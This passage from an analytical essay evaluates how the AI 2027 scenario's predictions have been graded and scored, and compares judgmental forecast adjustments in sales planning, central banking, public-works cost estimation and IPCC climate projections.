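The 17% caused the most confusion. The blog Second Thoughts called the speed-up of software research the most important part of the forecast, and took the figure to mean that the speed-up was only 17% of the predicted level. Kokotajlo replied that the speed-up had grown about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point. The team wrote the scenario before METR published its experiment in which AI slowed developers down, and later lowered its estimate of the speed-up for early 2025. In the same exchange, Lifland described progress as 17% slower than predicted, which was probably a slip, since that would mean 83% of the predicted pace.

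The measured pace of progress can depend heavily on the starting point. Suppose, for example, that the scenario has the speed-up growing from 1.3x to 1.7x, and the forecasters later decide that it grew from 1.0x to 1.4x. Measured from 1.3x, the speed-up has grown by 0.1 of the expected 0.4, a pace of 25%. Measured from 1.0x, it has grown by the full 0.4, a pace of 100%. The 25% figure correctly reflects that AI helps less than the scenario assumed, but it understates how fast the speed-up grew.

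Market prices are easier to observe but unstable. In the February grading, valuations were at 44% of the scenario's pace. Within a few months, Lifland thought they were about on trend, because private markets were pricing the leading companies near the $1 trillion that the scenario gave for April 2026. A reader who trusted only official valuations still considered them behind.

Even a precise estimate of the pace of benchmark progress helps forecast the milestone only if benchmarks track progress toward it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict faster benchmark gains. It also pointed out that a forecaster who considers benchmarks a poor guide to real ability can expect both fast gains and a late date. This matters for the time-horizon row because METR measures benchmark tasks.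 Naam reported that the time horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in the scenario. Grading the scenario against that series would lower the multiplier.

### Why a constant pace is an assumption

The formula applies the average pace so far to every remaining month. In February the forecasters did not trust this assumption, because they expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow. Applying a pace of 65% alone put the scenario's takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then chose settings for the AI Futures Model that reproduced those dates without a slowdown. Adding the slowdown moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The August conversion to mid-2027 does not include this correction, though the reason for it still applied.

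The two gradings suggest that the pace was rising. If events moved at 65% of the scenario's pace over its first nine months, to the end of 2025, and at 75% over its first 16.5 months, to mid-August 2026, they moved at about 87% in between. At that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-June 2027, about six weeks earlier than under the formula. This calculation assumes the gradings are comparable, but they are only partly so.

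By November the change was far larger. Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up METR had found at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. A closely related measure had been the worst on the list nine months earlier. Five months ahead after 19 months is a pace of about 126%, and the formula then puts the automated coder in August 2026, more than a year before Kokotajlo's own median. Either the estimate of the speed-up was too high, or the scenario had linked the speed-up to the wrong level of ability, an error that rescaling dates cannot fix.

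Events can also differ in kind from those in the scenario. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and gives them priority for chips. The forecasters found no sign that this had happened and called the passage "more of a miss". Their method includes checking whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they have not said how many such misses would make them stop rescaling.

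### Forecasters as their own graders

The team that wrote the scenario also picked the metrics, estimated the values that nobody can observe, and chose 75% from a range of 70% to 90%. Using the midpoint, 80%, would have given June 2027. Lifland called the figure for the speed-up of software research "more of an educated guess". The biggest error in August was on public attention to AI, where the chosen survey showed no progress. The forecasters wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. They may be right, but replacing measures because their results are disappointing biases the overall grade upwards.

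Some predictions were too vague to grade. One reader asked how the forecasters could judge a company's lead without naming the leader. Another prediction was that companies would update their models "frequently", a word with no agreed meaning.

The team graded its own predictions, but it published them in advance, listed the grades in a spreadsheet and explained its averaging, so readers can regrade the scenario. Outside measurement is better still, but it can also be hard to check. METR worked independently at Anthropic, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish as accepting that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check.

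Kokotajlo found it interesting that the pace estimate agreed with the three methods in the AI Futures Model. But the grading relies on much of the same evidence as those methods, since it uses revenue, time horizons and a measure closely related to uplift.

### Scoring an adjustment

A pace multiplier grades a scenario, which has dates but no probabilities. To grade an adjustment, a reader can apply a scoring rule to the model's probability and to the adjusted one. One such rule, the logarithmic score, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened:

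score = ln(p) if the event happens, and ln(1 − p) if it does not

Here p is the probability of the event. A forecaster who was certain scores 0 if right and minus infinity if wrong. All other scores fall in between, so a score closer to zero is better. Forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they believe, so they have no incentive to exaggerate.

Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that some event happens by a certain date, and a forecaster cuts this to 20%.

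| Outcome | Score of the model (30%) | Score after adjustment (20%) | Effect of the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | −1.20 | −1.61 | −0.41 |
| The event does not happen | −0.36 | −0.22 | +0.13 |

The adjustment loses about three times as much in one case as it gains in the other, but the forecaster thinks the losing case is much less likely. The adjustment improves the score on average if the true probability of the losing case is below about 25%.

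A single event is weak evidence about whether an adjustment improved a forecast. A reader who starts out trusting both forecasts equally should become 53% confident in the adjusted forecast if the event does not happen, and 60% confident in the model's if it does. If the true probability is 20%, the adjustment improves the score by only 0.026 per event on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. It would take about 280 independent events of this kind for the average gain to reach twice its standard error. The 15 predictions in *AI 2027* are not independent of one another, because most of them depend on the general speed of AI progress.

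Larger differences between forecasts take fewer events to detect. Kokotajlo's August model, which gave less than 4% to the speed-up inferred in November, gets a log score below −3.2 on that event, whereas a forecast of 20% would have scored −1.6. However, no forecaster had published an adjusted probability for the speed-up, so this result can't be used to score the adjustments.

After the December 2025 release, a reader of the AI Futures Project had asked for this kind of test, wanting to know whether anyone could check the model before an automated coder arrived or 2031 ended. The reader suggested smaller milestones, with a public record of each named forecaster's predictions. Kokotajlo told another reader that he was eager for real data on how much AI was speeding up research, so that the team could compare it with the model and change the parameters. That would improve the model, and a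 separate probability from each forecaster before the data arrived would also have tested their judgment.

### When the published adjustments come due

Kokotajlo's 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 has the earliest date. He did not publish the model's figure for the same event. If it was 5%, for example, his adjustment would lose 0.04 in log score if nothing crazy happens and gain 0.59 if it does. "Things going crazy" is also too vague to score. A reader could argue that a doubling of the pace of progress at one company counts, and unless Kokotajlo defines the event before the year ends, people will decide whether it happened according to their views of the forecast.

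A better-defined forecast comes due at about the same time. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined "powerful AI" precisely and gave about a 6% chance that it would exist by early 2027. The author also wished Anthropic had made predictions about the steps leading up to it.

The scenario also predicts several figures for the end of 2026, including annualized revenue of $55 billion for the leading company, a 1.9x speed-up of software research, and an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks on a central path of the 2025 model. All are single values, so they can be used to update the pace multiplier but cannot be given a logarithmic score. Lifland's team expected time horizons to become harder to measure by then.

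The next table covers adjustments for which the forecasters published both probabilities. A positive number means that the adjustment improves on the model's score.

| Adjustment | Comes due | Model | Adjusted | Effect if it arrives in time | Effect if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead, automated coder | January 2030 | 70% | 60% | −0.15 | +0.29 |
| Halstead, automated coder | January 2035 | nearly 90% | 80% | −0.12 | +0.69 |
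| Lifland, superintelligence within a year | one year after an automated coder | 26% | 30% | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Lifland, superintelligence within three years | three years after an automated coder | 43% | 60% | +0.33 | −0.35 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, all five survival factors | January 2043 | 1.1% | 0.4% | −1.01 | +0.01 |

If transformative AGI has not arrived by 2043, the survival factors will have improved the score by less than a hundredth of a point, and the result won't show whether they were sensible. If it has arrived, they will have worsened the score by a full point, but the technical estimates will look far worse.

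Kokotajlo's one-month adjustment will never change his score much. His August forecast assigns an average of about four percentage points to each month between January and November 2027, so the model's probability by November should be near 46%, compared with his 50%. That difference would raise or lower his score by about 0.08, depending on the outcome.

The gap between the forecasters is easier to test than any of their adjustments. Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance that an automated coder will arrive by April 2030, and Lifland gives a little over 50%. If none has arrived by then, Kokotajlo will get a log score of −2.3 and Lifland about −0.7. If one has, Kokotajlo will score almost 0.6 higher than Lifland. These scores assume that people can agree on whether an automated coder has arrived, and that no deliberate slowdown has voided the forecasts.

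The late tails of these forecasts will take decades to score. Kokotajlo's 6% chance that AGI will still not exist in 2050 cannot be scored before then unless AGI arrives first. If an automated coder arrives in the 2030s, that will be almost no evidence of whether Lifland was right in December 2025 to extend his 90th percentile to 2085.

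## Results from fields that score judgmental adjustments

Forecasters in other fields also adjust models by judgment, and some learn within weeks whether an adjustment helped. Supply planners and economists have the most evidence. Officials who estimate the cost of public works can base the size of their adjustments on past projects. Climate scientists have used a stated rule to widen their models' range, although nobody can yet check the result for the end of the century.

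### Sales forecasts

In the largest early study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies based in Britain. A drug company, a food manufacturer and a maker of cleaning products forecast sales monthly, and a retailer forecast weekly. Software projected each product's sales from its past sales. Staff from forecasting, marketing, sales and production then met and changed some of the projections, for example because they had planned a promotion. The researchers had the software's forecast, the final forecast and the actual sales for each product, so they could measure how each change affected the forecast's accuracy.

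On average, adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction.

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, the 2006 working paper behind the study, reports that planners adjusted about 70% of the manufacturers' forecasts and about 10% of the retailer's. The table shows the error (the gap between forecast and sales, as a percentage of sales) before and after adjustment. The averages leave out the most extreme 2% of values.

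| Adjustment | Number | Average error, software | Average error, adjusted | Median error, software | Median error, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

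The manufacturers' downward adjustments cut the average error by 20.3 percentage points, and their upward adjustments raised it by 10.5. Weighted by the number of adjustments in each direction, these effects give the net gain of 3.6 points that Fildes and Goodwin (2007) reported in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*. Without the upward adjustments, the gain across the same forecasts would have been about 9 points.

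Upward adjustments did better on the medians than on the averages. At the manufacturers, a typical one reduced the error slightly, but a few very bad ones worsened the average. The measure also favours low forecasts, because a forecast that is too low can never miss by more than 100% of sales, while one that is too high can miss by any amount. This explains part of the advantage of downward adjustments but probably not all of it, since they also did better on the medians.

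Fildes and Goodwin attributed the difference between upward and downward adjustments to optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. They thought large adjustments did better because planners need nerve to make them and usually do so only when they have reliable information about a coming event. At the manufacturers, 74% of the larger upward adjustments were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones.

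A ban on small adjustments did not work, however. When the researchers tried correction rules on later data, leaving out the smaller half of the manufacturers' downward adjustments raised the average error on those adjustments from 29.8% to 36.0%. Halving every adjustment reduced the error on upward ones from 42.5% to 38.1%, but raised it on downward ones from 29.8% to 49.3%. The best general method, which needs a long record of scored adjustments, used past data to estimate how much weight to give each company's upward and downward adjustments. It cut the error on the retailer's upward adjustments from 47.7% to 27.4%.

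Another reason for the retailer's poor results was that its staff were often estimating how much stock would cover nearly any level of demand and calling that number a forecast. Their numbers were therefore scored as predictions of demand, which they often were not meant to be. The AI Futures Project's changed use of "all-things-considered" risks the same confusion.

The quality of the model matters too. For the retailer, repeating the last period's sales was more accurate on average than either the software's forecast or the adjusted one. Some adjustments may therefore have helped because the model was weak, which would not show that people can improve a strong one.

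Planners did not always learn from their errors, even when outcomes came quickly. The software showed past errors poorly, and planners could not use their notes to explain earlier adjustments. In a survey, 69% of companies claimed to record the reason for each adjustment, but none of the four companies studied collected this information effectively. After manufacturers' planners adjusted a product's forecast in the wrong direction, their upward adjustments in the next period were wrong 43% of the time, compared with 34% for upward adjustments in general.

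A later analysis is less favourable to judgment. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined around 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only slightly more than half of products. Goodwin and Fildes, presenting the work at a conference, again reported that downward adjustments were more effective than upward ones.

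### Economic forecasts

Economists often adjust a model with an "add factor", a number they add to the result of one of its equations. Suppose an equation predicts wage growth of 3%, but its predictions have been one percentage point too low all year. The forecaster adds one point, and the rest of the model then uses 4%. Bernardi (2017), in *Benchmarking Judgmentally Adjusted Forecasts (Digest Summary)*, warned investors that such adjustments are often undisclosed.

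In *Man vs. Model?* (1990), Stephen McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared four prominent forecasters who made judgmental adjustments to their models with three models run without adjustment. The adjusted forecasts were more accurate overall, with important exceptions. Because this result could reflect the quality of the models as well as the judgment, he also compared adjusted and unadjusted forecasts from the same models. Adjustment improved accuracy more often than not, again with significant exceptions, but forecasters tended to adjust too far.

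The adjusted forecasts' advantage over one mechanical benchmark shrank as the forecast horizon lengthened. For one measure of prices, the mechanical forecast was nearly as accurate as the adjusted one three quarters ahead. Economists often know things about the current quarter that are not yet in the model's data, but this knowledge helps less with later quarters. If the same pattern held for AI, judgment would help least with forecasts several years ahead.

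Central banks rely heavily on judgment. After large errors in its inflation forecasts in the early 2020s, the Bank of England commissioned a review from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that the Bank's main model had lost much of its influence and that staff combined several models with judgment. The committee that sets interest rates then adjusted the forecasts using its own judgment. For example, its members believed that inflation was feeding into wages more strongly than the models implied, so they changed the forecasts for both inflation and wages.

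Bank staff record these judgments from quarter to quarter, which is better documentation than the supply companies had. But each quarter's judgments are typically added to those of earlier quarters. Bernanke warned that small changes to the previous forecast, together with judgments that "paper over problems with the models", could delay recognition of real changes in the economy. A modeller who keeps adding a point to the wage equation has less reason to find out why it fails.

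He recommended that staff point out significant errors and regularly examine any variable whose forecast consistently depends mainly on judgment. He also suggested re-running past forecasts with the actual values of outside factors such as energy prices. The remaining error must then come from the model or the judgments, and further runs could separate the two. AI forecasters could similarly re-run an old model with the measured growth in compute and then remove each adjustment in turn.

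The Bank's forecasts are conditional on assumptions that its committee does not always believe. The committee could offset such an assumption by adjusting another part of the forecast, but Bernanke objected that this would mislead financial markets about its view of interest rates. An AI forecaster would similarly mislead readers if it assumed no deliberate slowdown but moved its forecast dates slightly later in case one happened.

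The Bank also used its past forecast errors to set the width of its "fan charts", which show a range of outcomes that spreads out over time. Staff used the errors since 2004 and gave less weight to those of 2020. The committee could then widen or narrow the range, which it rarely did, or shift probability to one side, which it did more often. Bernanke thought the charts had "weak conceptual foundations" and attracted little public attention, and he recommended publishing the record of errors directly. The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of his recommendations.

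He found that the Bank's accuracy had worsened sharply, but about as much as other central banks' had. According to *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate relative to common benchmarks. These comparisons score the whole forecast, so they cannot show whether the committee's judgments improved it.

### Public works

Promoters of large projects tend to underestimate costs and delays. In its *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* on optimism bias, the UK Treasury instructs officials to correct for this with explicit adjustments based on data from past or similar projects. The guidance includes a table of percentages, known as uplifts, for different types of project. They come from the consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 study of past overruns, and officials should use them only when they lack better evidence.

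Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, developed a fuller version of this approach called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster collects similar past projects, finds the distribution of their overruns, and uses it to decide how much to add to the new project's estimate for an acceptable chance of staying within budget. The details of the new project matter mainly for choosing the comparison group.

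In an invented example, ten past rail projects overran their estimates by −5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 40%, 55%, 70% and 120%, and the promoters of a new line estimate that it will cost £200 million. The median overrun is 30%, so a budget of £260 million has about an even chance of being enough. Eight of the ten projects overran by 55% or less, so a budget of £310 million has about an 80% chance. The calculation does not change if the promoters believe their line will be better managed, since promoters of the earlier lines probably believed the same about theirs.

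The main weakness is the choice of comparison group. If an official excludes the project with the 120% overrun because it was unusual, seven of the remaining nine overran by 40% or less. A budget of £280 million then seems nearly as safe as £310 million did before, so a promoter who wants a lower figure can dispute the choice of group instead of the uplift. The Treasury also expects officials to adjust for a project's unique characteristics, which reintroduces judgment. Even a carefully chosen group may be small or unrepresentative, and Mott MacDonald included a section on the limits of its sample.

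The correction may also change the estimates it corrects. Fildes and colleagues raised the concern that forecasters in companies might distort their figures in advance to cancel an automatic correction. A promoter who expects a 30% uplift can submit an estimate 23% lower and end up with the original number. Fildes and Goodwin note that some underestimates may be deliberate, to win contracts, and an uplift for honest optimism would not stop these. An uplift may also double count risks if the estimate already includes a contingency allowance. The Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* has a separate chapter on how uplifts and contingency allowances relate.

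An explicit uplift is still better than what the Treasury did before. In the preface to an earlier edition of *The Green Book*, its appraisal manual, HM Treasury explained that its old 6% discount rate had often implicitly contained other allowances, including one for optimism. A discount rate reduces the value of future benefits and costs so they can be compared with present ones. That edition cut the rate to 3.5% and made the correction for optimism explicit. At 6%, a benefit of £100 million is worth £75 million if it arrives in five years and £17 million if it arrives in 30. At 3.5%, those values are £84 million and £36 million. The old rate therefore greatly reduced the value of distant benefits but barely corrected for construction costs that overrun in the first few years.

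A hidden adjustment in an AI timeline model can have the same fault. Slowing a growth rate to account for a possible war lengthens every run of the simulation a little, whereas a war would occur in only some runs and delay those a great deal.

### Climate projections

In its Fifth Assessment Report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had to judge how likely future temperatures were to fall within the range projected by dozens of climate models. The range ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the models, so a literal reading would give a 90% chance. The IPCC called it only "likely", which means a probability of 66% to 100% in the chapter *Long-term Climate Change*.

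This rule widens the distribution without moving its centre. A draft of the chapter put warming by 2081–2100 at 2.6 to 4.8°C above the 1986–2005 level under the highest of four emissions scenarios, a range centred on 3.7°C. If temperatures follow a normal distribution and the range contains 66% of the probability, the standard deviation is about 1.7 times as large as it would be if the range contained 90%. The 90% range then becomes 1.8 to 5.6°C, and the chance of more than 4.8°C rises from 5% to 17%. This is the most widening the rule implies, because "likely" allows any probability above 66%.

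The IPCC's justification was that the true uncertainty is greater than the spread of the models, because it also includes other sources of error and different levels of confidence in the models. Climate models also share assumptions, so they can all be wrong in the same direction, as the AI Futures Project's three methods could.

The rule limited tuning because it treated all four scenarios the same way and left the central estimates unchanged, so nobody could use it to raise or lower the projected warming. But the 66% figure came from a standard scale of probability words, not from a record of past errors, and a scale with different categories would have produced a different amount of widening.

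For near-term projections, scientists could also use observations. Hawkins's *Near-term global surface temperature projections in IPCC AR5* shows an overall "likely" range beside several estimates, one of which adds the models' trends to the temperature observed in 2012. Using observations can shift the centre of a range as well as change its width, much as a measured pace of progress shifts the dates in an AI scenario.

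If the full 1.7-fold widening is applied to the invented timeline model at the start of the report, using a logarithmic scale for waiting times, the median stays at 4 years and the 80% interval grows from 1.5–10.7 years to about 0.75–22 years. The chance of arrival within 1.5 years rises from 10% to 23%, so the rule does not simply make a forecast more conservative. Lifland's December 2025 adjustment increased the distance between his median and 90th percentile by only about a tenth on the same scale.

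Climate models' ranges may need more widening than the range from Lifland's timeline simulation did. The IPCC started from the differences between separate models, while a timeline simulation already varies its uncertain inputs widely. But Lifland's simulation used only one structure, and the IPCC's widening also allowed for structural errors.

### Whether the evidence applies to AI timelines

Four conditions make it possible to correct a judgmental adjustment, and the fields differ in which they have.

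| Field | Repeated forecasts | Wait for the outcome | Written reasons | Reference class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Tens of thousands | A week or a month | Poor in the four companies | Each product's past adjustments, which the companies rarely reviewed |
| Economics | Four rounds a year at the Bank of England | Up to three years | Staff keep records | The Bank's own past errors |
| Public works | One or a few per project, over many projects | Years | Guidance requires explicit adjustments | Overruns on similar projects |
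| Climate | One major assessment every several years | Decades for long-term warming | A stated rule for the range | None for warming late this century |
| AI timelines | A few updates a year | Years to decades | Good in the best cases | None for the milestone, some for inputs |

AI timeline forecasters therefore have written reasons for their adjustments, at least in the AI Futures Project's updates, but hardly any scored outcomes. In this respect they are more like climate scientists than sales planners. The closest thing to an uplift is Todd's rule for correcting company leaders' forecasts, but it rests on only 18 months of evidence.

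The best argument that this evidence applies to AI timelines is that the documented errors come from human habits that don't depend on the subject. Sales planners found explanations for random movements, gave too much weight to recent data and shared their colleagues' hopes. AI forecasters face the same temptations and get less feedback to correct them. Kokotajlo lowered his required time horizon after a single impressive model, which could be a sound response to new information or the recency bias that Fildes and Goodwin saw in review meetings. Software developers in METR's early 2025 experiment also overestimated how much time AI saved them, which resembles planners' optimism about promotions.

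The direction of the bias may not carry over to AI timelines. Sales staff usually hope for high sales, but AI forecasters' hopes vary. An employee of an AI company might want early dates because they make the company more valuable, while a safety researcher might dread early dates but have built a career on warning about them. The sales data don't support a general rule such as "distrust adjustments towards earlier dates", but they do suggest asking what outcome the forecaster's colleagues would like.

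The strongest argument against applying these results to AI timelines is that timeline models have no comparable mechanical forecast to use as a baseline. In the sales study, the software's forecast contained no judgment about the coming month, so researchers could subtract it and measure what people added. An AI timeline model's output already contains judgment, because the people who adjust it also chose many of its inputs. If Lifland's published median proves better than his model's, both will still reflect his own judgment, so the result will not show whether judgment beats calculation.

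Sales planners improved forecasts when they knew about a specific event that the software had missed, such as an upcoming promotion. Some adjustments to AI timelines also account for something specific, including Halstead's allowance for the automation of hardware production. Lifland's allowance for unknown mistakes does not, because he cannot say what the mistakes are. It most resembles the IPCC's widening rule, but the IPCC kept the central estimate fixed, while Lifland moved his median later.

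The evidence that adjustments do harm therefore applies more readily to AI than the evidence that they help. In sales and economics, adjustments seem to have helped only when forecasters saw outcomes quickly, had special information, or both. Optimism and over-reaction to recent events can make adjustments harmful without either condition.

AI forecasters could gather some of the missing evidence by forecasting quantities that become known within months, such as company revenue, benchmark scores and measured time horizons. Each forecaster would record a mechanical extrapolation and an adjusted forecast before the result is known. Three people doing this for five quantities every quarter would produce 60 scored pairs a year. At that rate, collecting the 280 events needed in the earlier scoring example would take nearly five years, and longer in practice because the quantities tend to move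 together. Larger adjustments would need fewer pairs to show a result. Even a clear result would not establish that someone who improves forecasts of next quarter's revenue can also improve a date for the automated coder.
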